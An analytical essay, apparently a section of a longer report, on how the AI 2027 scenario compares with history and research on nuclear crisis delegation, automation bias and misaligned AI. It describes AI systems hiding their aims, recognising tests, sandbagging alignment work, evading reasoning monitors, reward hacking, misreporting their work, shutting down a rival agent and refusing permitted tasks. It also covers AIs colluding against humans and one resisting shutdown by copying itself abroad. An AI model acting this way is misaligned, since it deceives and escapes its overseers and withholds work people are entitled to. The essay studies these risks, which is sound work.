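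On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). An intelligence chief might be the first to see that a rival was catching up, or that an American model was deceiving its developers. He could make the President more cautious if he looked for signs of deception, or less cautious if he looked for signs of a rival's progress.

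The President in AI 2027 is reluctant to slow the race, like the real one, but the story's AI company is less cautious than the real companies were in 2026. Government policy may matter more once a Chinese competitor is close and a laboratory has serious evidence that its AI is misaligned. A chief executive who wanted to stop would then need a president willing to protect the company's position or negotiate with Beijing. If the president preferred to race, he could put heavy pressure on the company to continue, or look for another company that would.

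The pauses of 2026 were also short compared with America's lead of about seven months over China. OpenAI's two-week pause used up at most about a fifteenth of it. In October 2027, a two-week pause would have used up almost a quarter of OpenBrain's lead. At its speed of research, OpenBrain would also have given up about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. No company has yet paused with a Chinese competitor that close, or during a military crisis.

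## Do leaders in a crisis hand authority to machines or take it back?

In AI 2027, American commanders reluctantly take humans out of the loop in 2028, because they fear new Chinese weapons and Agent-5 promises a defence against them. Cold War governments also delegated some authority over nuclear weapons, usually to officers and occasionally to machines, in case an attack came too fast for leaders to respond. But in the worst crisis of the period, leaders on both sides tightened their control.

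### Permission in advance

A Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, or less if fired from a submarine. A strike on Washington might have left nobody to order a response. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave several senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they had no time to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who had lost contact with Washington could start a nuclear war on his own. Kennedy left the permission in place, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it in 1964.

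Soviet leaders had the same fear in the early 1980s, when the United States was preparing to put missiles in West Germany that the Soviets thought could hit Moscow within ten minutes. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, known as the "dead hand", which leaders would switch on during a crisis. If Perimeter then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it would pass authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting the order to fire. The engineers had considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts the Soviet Union never put one into service.

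Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made war less likely. A leader warned of an attack could switch it on and wait, because the Soviet Union could retaliate even if he died. Without the system, he would have had a few minutes to decide whether to fire on a warning that might be false. By the same reasoning, an admiral in the fleet off Taiwan has less reason to attack first if his ships can automatically shoot down missiles that are already close.

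Commanders now also delegate because they have more information than people can read. The American armed forces' Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that twenty people using Maven in an American army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders within minutes what used to take hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions, but if they had stopped trusting the software, they would have struggled to hire two thousand staff to replace it during the war.

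A crisis makes both delegating and refusing to delegate more dangerous. Suppose that over a week the fleet's automatic mode would save a ship with probability *q* and shoot down a harmless aircraft with probability *e*. If losing a ship costs *L* and shooting down the aircraft costs *M*, it makes sense to switch to automatic if

*qL* > *eM*

In an invented example, a standoff raises *q* from almost nothing to 2 per cent, while crowded skies and jammed radar raise *e* to half a per cent. An admiral who considers the two losses equally bad should switch. A president who counts shooting down a Chinese airliner as ten times as bad as losing a ship, because it could start a war, should forbid the switch, since ten times half a per cent is more than 2 per cent. Both are reasoning correctly, so the outcome depends on which of them has the final say and on whether the president hears about the setting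 at all.

### Kennedy tightens his grip

In October 1962 Kennedy was at least as worried about an accident as about a surprise attack. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might attack the American nuclear missiles in Turkey, so Kennedy had the Pentagon send the missile crews a new order not to fire without his specific approval, even if they came under attack. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned the head of the navy about exactly how a warship would stop a Soviet vessel. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to bomb the missile site if that happened, but he held off.

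Nikita Khrushchev was also tightening central control. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired that missile without asking Moscow. The same day, Moscow repeated that they must not use any nuclear weapon without its approval, including the short-range ones they had brought to fight off an invasion.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was completely in control during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The air force had loaded them when the alert level went up, which gave individual pilots nuclear weapons while Kennedy was trying to keep every decision about their use to himself. The two leaders also had thirteen days, whereas a leader with ten minutes to decide would not have time to question an admiral about procedure.

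Both men were taking authority back from officers, who might panic, misunderstand an order or have different priorities. A leader with the same fears today might automate, because a machine doesn't argue or panic. He could write the rules himself and remove everyone between him and the weapon. That would look like centralisation, and he might sincerely think he had more control. But he would have removed anyone who might do what Petrov did, and he would depend on his rules working in situations he hadn't imagined.

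### Old habits under threat

Kennedy's behaviour fits a more general pattern. In "Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior" (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on how individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats. They argued that a threatened organisation tends to let fewer people make decisions, take in less information, and fall back on what it already knows how to do. This can work well if the threat resembles one the organisation has prepared for, but works badly in a new situation.

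Their theory suggests that a sudden handover is less likely. Frightened leaders who are keeping decisions to themselves are unlikely to turn to an unfamiliar system, especially one that nobody has tried in a real emergency. The theory is less reassuring about systems they already use routinely. If decisions that fifty people used to share now reach only five, each of them has ten times as much to decide and fewer people to ask. They will probably rely more on whatever already summarises the news for them. In AI 2027, cabinet members are already talking to Agent-5 for hours a day when the generals give it more control.

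In the Cold War, too, neither the US nor the Soviet government invented a new form of delegation in the middle of a crisis. Eisenhower gave his permission in peacetime, and Soviet engineers spent years building Perimeter so that a leader could switch it on within minutes. In a standoff over Taiwan, how much authority passes to machines may therefore depend mainly on what the US and Chinese armed forces have already installed, tested and written into their plans.

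### Do people do what the machine tells them?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people follow an AI's advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

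People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, a tendency that levelled off among people who knew the most. A minister who has used a chatbot for a year but has never seen one tested may therefore be among the people most likely to trust AI too much.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These seem to be percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18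 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when testing was still going on (4.6 per cent). For the public, the two figures were almost the same. An army would want its officers to weigh advice as the cadets did, and the result suggests that training can reduce automation bias, although cadets may differ from other young people in ways unrelated to their training.

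Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. The figure is probably much too high. It counts anyone who didn't switch to the AI's answer, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in about 44 per cent of them, so there would be around 520 trials if none were excluded, and the analysis includes 516.

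Answering a survey for bonus course points is very different from making decisions on a warship under attack. The survey also didn't test whether people fail to act because the machine has given no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. People are therefore less likely to question a target-recognition system's error if the system has been right all year.

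Officers with only seconds to decide won't always defer to a machine. In combat, crews have wrongly rejected a system's output as well as wrongly trusted it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three airmen. An official review found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

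### The principals look for an off switch

Leaders may respond quite differently if the AI caused the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran from the spring of 2025, each with different players. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories.

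In all four exercises, the players tried to shut down the affected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They wanted to take authority back but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether a large coordinated shutdown was possible, or what it would do to the economy. They would also have needed help from the companies, many of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some players wanted physical switches built into robots and vehicles because the rogue agents might block an order sent over a network.

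In every exercise, some players also asked for plans to quickly develop and deploy AI for cyberdefence against the uncontrollable AI that had caused the emergency. A government could have good reasons to do this, because people may be too slow to defend a network against thousands of automated attackers. This is also how OpenBrain comes to trust Agent-4 with its security in AI 2027.

Players spent much of the discussion on China. If Beijing was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. A government that wrongly blamed Beijing in the first week might send its fleet to confront China, whose cooperation it needed most.

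These exercises show what fairly well-informed Americans say they would want, but the report gives no count of how many wanted each thing. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and only seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who attend crisis meetings. The scenario also told the players that the AI systems were the enemy. A committee facing Chinese warships, with its own AI apparently on its side, would have much less reason to shut that AI down.

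### What the models advise

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game held at George Mason University in December 2023, in which two committees separately managed the same Taiwan crisis. One was made up of people, and the language model GPT-4 played every member of the other. The organisers adapted the scenario from one by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block its rescue. The human team threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly reacted to events and tried to calm them.

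A third team of people played China against each committee. It backed down against the human committee but attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, when facing GPT-4. The game doesn't show that caution invites attack, because it took place only once, the Chinese team consisted of Americans, and the organisers hadn't fully separated them from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and it sometimes ignored the organisers' questions.

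GPT-4's suggestions included some that the human committee hadn't considered, such as plans for evacuation and for explaining American policy to the public. Although the players were much more aggressive than GPT-4, they said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had proposed them.

Later tests found much less caution. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict what the other will do, announce an intention and then choose an action, which may not match the announcement. The 30 possible actions range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a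 concession, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

One of the models, GPT-5.2, was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated much further in games with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. An officer who had practised with the model in unhurried exercises would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. She might then have turned to it when time was short and its advice was likely to be most aggressive.

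The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Payne's games also had winners and losers, and some descriptions of the leaders encouraged risk-taking, so a model that played to win would have had little reason to concede.

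For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models single questions, each with a fixed set of options. They built 9,514 prompts from 151 scenarios and gave each prompt to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crises where the models could escalate, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Google's Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate at all.

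The two studies disagree less than these figures make it seem. Payne's two-player games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained around 31 decisions. If a model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of decisions, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from playing against an opponent who escalates too. If a government asked a model for advice every hour during a two-week standoff, the situation would be much more like Payne's games than like a single question.

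Jensen and colleagues also found that all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. That figure may make the answers seem less consistent than they were, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs on only about 44 per cent of prompts. But about one answer in seven would still be different, and a president who received a single briefing wouldn't know whether it contained the model's usual answer.

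Adding two sentences to the prompt, one about a threat to the country's survival and one mentioning a nuclear strike as an option, made nuclear choices more common for three of the models. The aide who writes the prompt therefore has some influence over the advice, perhaps without knowing it. People sometimes argue that giving AI more of a decision in a crisis would make the decision calmer, but these results suggest it wouldn't do so reliably. They don't show that leaders would follow the advice.

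### Pledges and a contract

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a joint statement on this in Peru in November 2024. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two countries might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail, though Chinese analysts expected the leaders to focus on broader matters, such as how to communicate about military AI in a crisis.

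Leaders give up little by making these pledges, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine to choose when to start a nuclear war. The pledges still matter, because an official who proposed such a machine would have to explain why the president should break his word. But they protect only the leader's power to decide. According to Chin and colleagues, a leader stays in control only if he can also sense what is happening and act on his decision. A president could keep the whole decision for himself while software chose which radar signals were reported to him.

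The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces already uses AI to interpret incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that one of the strategy's five main tasks is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network. That would make the person with the final say on a nuclear launch more dependent on machines for information. It doesn't let AI launch anything, though, and better information could prevent a false alarm.

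The rules are looser for conventional weapons. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, so a commander could set an air defence system to fire automatically without violating the directive.

In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over who should set such limits. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use the models for either purpose, but that a supplier couldn't tell the armed forces how to operate. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, Trump told federal agencies to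 stop using its products. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

The dispute is easier to explain as the government taking authority for itself than as the Pentagon wanting to hand it to AI. Kennedy did much the same with his admirals, though here the authority came from a company. But a government that removes a supplier's restrictions keeps the option of automating later, when a crisis might make it look necessary. The dispute also took place as a war approached, and by early March American forces were relying on AI to speed up their operations against Iran.

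Chinese officers have their own reasons to hesitate. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University examined articles in Chinese-language journals and found many defence experts who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. They worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems whose reasoning nobody could explain. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat experience to use in training or testing AI systems. The Communist Party is also very reluctant to let anything else control its armed forces, presumably including software.

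The same Party has complained for years that many of its officers can't judge a situation or make decisions under pressure. A leader who believed that might prefer even a mediocre machine to those officers. Published doubts also show what experts thought before a crisis, when caution carried no risk for them. They are good evidence that China isn't rushing to automate its command, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it were losing.

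### Slow to adopt, quick to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, give a broader reason to doubt a sudden handover. They argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that new methods take decades to spread through society, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, courts and insurers still rely largely on simple, decades-old statistical models, partly because people can check them.

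Their example of what happens otherwise is a sepsis-detection tool that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. They also argue that competition can reward caution. Uber and Cruise gave up on self-driving cars after serious accidents, while Waymo moved more slowly and is still in business.

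This is a strong objection to stories in which a cabinet hands the country to a system that is a few months old. The objection is weaker for armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. A hospital can see how well a new tool works in other hospitals, but an army gets little feedback between wars, and if it automates too much, secrecy can hide the failures for years.

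Maven supports part of their argument. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to analyse drone video, and about nine years later it was helping to run a large war. Wang describes the American use of AI against Iran as more extensive than in any earlier war. Armed forces can therefore be slow to adopt a system and then use it heavily once fighting starts. A war over Taiwan in 2028 would probably be fought largely with systems that the two sides were already testing in 2026.

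A general-purpose model might spread faster than Maven did, because officials can start using one within hours, without reorganizing their ministry. That would affect advice much more than weapons, which still need wiring, testing and people who know how to maintain them. A government could conceivably take years to approve an automatic missile battery while many of its senior officials were already asking a chatbot what to do about China.

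### Which grades a crisis makes likely

In a US–China crisis, decision-makers would almost certainly receive advice from machines, because they already do. It is harder to predict how often they would simply agree with it. The West Point results suggest that trained officers would catch some of the errors in advice they could check. A president and his advisers usually have less of this training, and in the first hours they may have no independent way to check the advice.

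Leaders are likely to give machines authority under veto in a few jobs where seconds count, such as shooting down incoming missiles and keeping intruders out of a network. Warships and missile batteries have had automatic modes for decades, so an officer can hand over control by changing a setting. Cyberdefence is more worrying, because a system that defends a network needs wide access to it, and even players who were fighting a rogue AI asked for more of this kind of defence. Leaders would probably let a machine launch nuclear weapons or start a war only if they expected to die before they could decide, since those were the decisions that leaders in 1962 controlled most tightly.

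A crisis of a few weeks seems too short to make a handover of authority permanent by itself, unless the AI can already resist its owners. Officers would still know how to do their jobs, and could still switch off most of the arrangements they made before the crisis. But Eisenhower's advance permission for some commanders to use nuclear weapons survived two changes of president, and leaving it in place was easier than arguing for being less prepared. If each standoff left a few more automatic modes switched on, a series of them could give machines much more authority than any leader would have agreed to hand over at once.

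## Would the AI systems turn on people, and could the handover be reversed?

After a standoff, officers can switch an automated air defence back to manual if the software follows their commands. In the race ending of AI 2027, people can no longer rely on this, because Agent-5 has aims its makers never intended and hides them until nobody can correct it. The unintended aims and the hiding are separate claims, since an AI could easily have the wrong aims without hiding them. People would then have a good chance of noticing and retraining it.

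### The wrong aims, and hiding them

Agent-3 has the wrong aims, but it isn't plotting against OpenBrain and mostly gets on with its job. It flatters its users, covers up failed experiments, and is honest only about things its training could check.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain how the model's aims go wrong. OpenBrain first trains the model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. It then trains the model to finish long, difficult tasks, which gradually undoes the first stage. The model learns a looser meaning of honesty that interferes less with its tasks. It also learns to gather information, acquire resources and impress people, because these help with almost any task, and in time it pursues them for their own sake. The authors call this their best-guess speculation and acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what aims such systems would have.

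The early part of this account has some support. The account cites a training run in which OpenAI's researchers caught a model cheating on its own grading, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The model had learned to do something its makers didn't intend, but it may have had no goal beyond the score.

Hiding its aims requires much more of Agent-4. It has to know that OpenBrain would retrain or replace it if those aims came out, and it has to care about this for months. OpenBrain constantly shuts down individual copies, and they don't mind, but the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company does while its staff come and go. Agent-4 also has to recognise tests, which it can do because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work. It does nearly all its work well, and holds back mainly on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

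OpenBrain's researchers also deliberately train some models to deceive them. Further training doesn't stop these models from deceiving, and the usual tests can't reliably detect them. So OpenBrain would probably not find out if Agent-4 were scheming, but this is no evidence that it is.

A clean test result means little if the AI can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and a harmless model passes the test 95 per cent of the time. If a schemer passes only 30 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 3 per cent. If a schemer passes 90 per cent of the time because it usually spots the test, a pass leaves the chance at about 9.5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

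In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies in the production web harm people without any hidden plan. Each company's objective is roughly to produce as much as it can, but in practice it is a large, opaque network of parameters, tuned for good business results in the software's early years. At first, good results depend on pleasing customers. Later the companies trade mostly with each other, and the same objective gives them no reason to protect people's air and water. Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, so somebody would have to notice the drift by watching what the companies did, at a time when most consumers were doing well.

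### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic's ratings of the danger from misalignment have risen slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in February 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low" for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, according to a report in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

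Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with several narrower claims, including that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which would include Agent-4's, is "very unlikely" and that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. But if a model did have such misalignment, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is therefore much more confident that it hasn't built an Agent-4 than that it could contain one. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 3 per cent chance of such a model and a 60 per cent chance of containing it would leave a 1.2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk would be lower if the model never tried to cause one or wasn't capable of it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

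The outside check on this part of Anthropic's risk report was fairly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find bad arguments but not evidence that the company had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

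METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July "were low", but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR doubted the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low.

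The behaviour that led to the higher rating came from tests designed to provoke it. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several Claude agents competed for resources and good scores in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also sometimes refused permitted tasks because it judged them harmful.

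OpenAI has begun to publish such cases too. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

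The last of these findings matters most for the stories. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Safer-1 can't plot because people can read its reasoning. thezvi expects that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning will soon be of little use where it matters most. But monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

Models from different companies differ widely in how often they reward hack, which means finding a way to score well without doing the actual task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates measured by the security company Gray Swan: 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can probably do a lot to reduce reward hacking. But OpenAI found that Astra, which had the lowest rate, also recognises tests more often,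 so some of its good behaviour may depend on knowing that it is being tested.

This behavior still falls well short of Agent-4's. These models cheated, overstated their work and attacked a rival agent, apparently to finish a task or get a better score. None of these cases shows a model pursuing one aim for months across thousands of copies, or sabotaging research so that its successor would share that aim. In the four break-ins covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated, but only on one attack. Today's models are much more like Agent-3, although in AI 2027 only six months separate Agent-3 from Agent-4.

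The story is closer to reality on how much AI research the AIs do, which determines how easily they could shape their successors. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times. thezvi also tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from its newer model, Mythos 5.2, is still low.

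### Would rival AIs make a deal?

In AI 2027, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other against the people they work for. A war would destroy factories and data centres that both want, and both would gain if people could no longer veto what they do.

Suppose each AI values control of everything at 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. War is then worth 0.4 to each AI, and an equal split is worth 0.5. If *q* is the chance that the deal stays secret and holds, and people shut down both AIs if it doesn't, the deal is better than serving people loyally if

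0.5*q* > *r*

where *r* is what people would let a loyal AI have. If *r* is 0.1, the AIs should make a deal that has more than a 20 per cent chance of working. If people would give an AI 0.3 for exposing its rival, the deal needs more than a 60 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that such a deal is least attractive early on, when people can still detect it and have plenty to offer.

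The two AIs want somewhat different things, which might make a deal easier. If one wants to explore space and the other wants the Earth's factories, both could be satisfied, but a deal would be harder if both wanted the same chips.

Trust is a bigger problem, since each AI would want to cooperate only until it could win alone. AI 2027 proposes a jointly designed successor that gradually replaces them both. If one of them breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight 30 per cent of its own side's machines as well as all of the other side's. This is clever, but it offers no protection at the beginning, when the successor runs nothing. It also requires the AIs to have solved the alignment problem, which their makers failed to do.

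Either AI might also do better by exposing the other. An American president would welcome the news that China's AI had offered to betray China, and Safer-4 reports such an offer in the slowdown ending. A misaligned AI has more reason to keep quiet, because investigators might ask how it knew and then examine it too. But the AI that makes the first offer can't be sure whether the other is misaligned.

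The automated businesses that divide up the planet in Critch's fast story don't need to trust each other as much. Each fortifies its own sector in case the others attack. They can see where the borders are, and they don't need to keep the deal secret because people can no longer stop them.

Real tests provide only weak evidence about whether rival states' AIs would cooperate. Mythos 5 shut down an agent that was competing with it, while the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together. The Mythos 5 case may be the better comparison, because the AIs of two hostile states would be competitors built by different people, but neither test involved a negotiation.

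### An AI that resists shutdown

Veld tells a story, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, in which rivalry gives a misaligned AI places to hide. OpenBrain's two close American rivals are NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. (Kokotajlo comments that its failure to resist was a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending.)

All three companies rush their models to market. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. After an outcry, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. By September 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims, so it uses its role in the company's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI studies the copy, talks to it in secret and joins forces with it. The hackers unknowingly bring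 the two AIs into contact, which makes their alliance easier to believe than the one in AI 2027.

After OpenBrain's safety memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model Elara-3 to test each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. Officials still conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, even though the United States may lose its lead as a result.

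DeepCent freezes its copies as well, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to cryptocurrency farms and small data centres around the world. In November it arranges for copies of itself to appear online for anyone to download. It tells leaders in dozens of countries that the Americans shut it down for refusing to serve their dominance. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it for minor tasks. It secretly helps criminals so that governments will want more protection. As war seems to approach, many governments let it choose targets for their drones and missiles.

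Agent-4 and its Chinese ally still put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on people fighting each other. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry but goes no further. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal that leaves people with the Earth and a quarter of space, and the White House accepts.

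According to Veld, close competition between companies has three main effects. It makes them less willing to slow down for safety. It also leads them to release powerful models sooner, so the public sees accidents while there is still time to react. Finally, more developers means more kinds of AI. If three companies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of building an aligned AI, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeded and a 97 per cent chance that at least one failed. In that case, competition helps only if the aligned AI can contain the others. Elara-3 can do this because people trust it and give it more computing power, but Agent-4 has the advantage of being willing to break laws and hurt people.

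Rivalry between countries mostly helps Agent-4, because every government that is more afraid of Washington than of a runaway AI gives Agent-4 somewhere to operate. Agent-4 makes the crisis worse to gain authority, so the conflict is partly a pretext, though these governments had reason to fear American power anyway.

Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo finds the ending a little too fast and too optimistic, but says such things happen quite often in the team's exercises. One reader doubted that four hospital deaths would change anything and guessed it would take about 10,000 deaths.

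### What people could still switch off

If an AI only gives advice, people can stop asking for it. In AI 2027, officials would find losing Agent-5 as disabling as losing their laptop and their best friend, but they could still govern without it, though badly at first. If the AI acts unless somebody stops it, people can change that setting, as long as enough of them still know how to do the work themselves.

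Once authority is locked in, people can reverse the handover only by cutting off the AI's power or destroying its machines. This may remain possible for longer than the stories' politics suggest. In AI 2027, most of the American leadership already relies on Agent-5 by December 2027, but Agent-5 decides against a coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". They don't try because nothing seems wrong. In the production web, people want to stop the companies, but too many people would starve if they did.

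Under the treaty that follows the AIs' deal in Veld's story, governments successfully switch off about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. The economy is in disarray for months but survives. This is a weak test of whether people could reverse a handover, because all the AIs want the treaty and advise their governments to keep to it. The earlier attempt to shut down Agent-4 is a better test, and it fails because no government controls all the places where Agent-4 can run.

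In a US–China standoff, the two governments could switch their AIs off together only if they had already agreed on how to check.

### Power, chips and repairs

An AI that killed everyone in 2027 would soon stop working. Data centres need constant electricity and cooling, and people run the power stations and replace broken parts. Chips can last for years, but making new ones takes a long chain of factories and suppliers. In Veld's story, even superhuman AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough new chips for the treaty, using factories that people still largely run.

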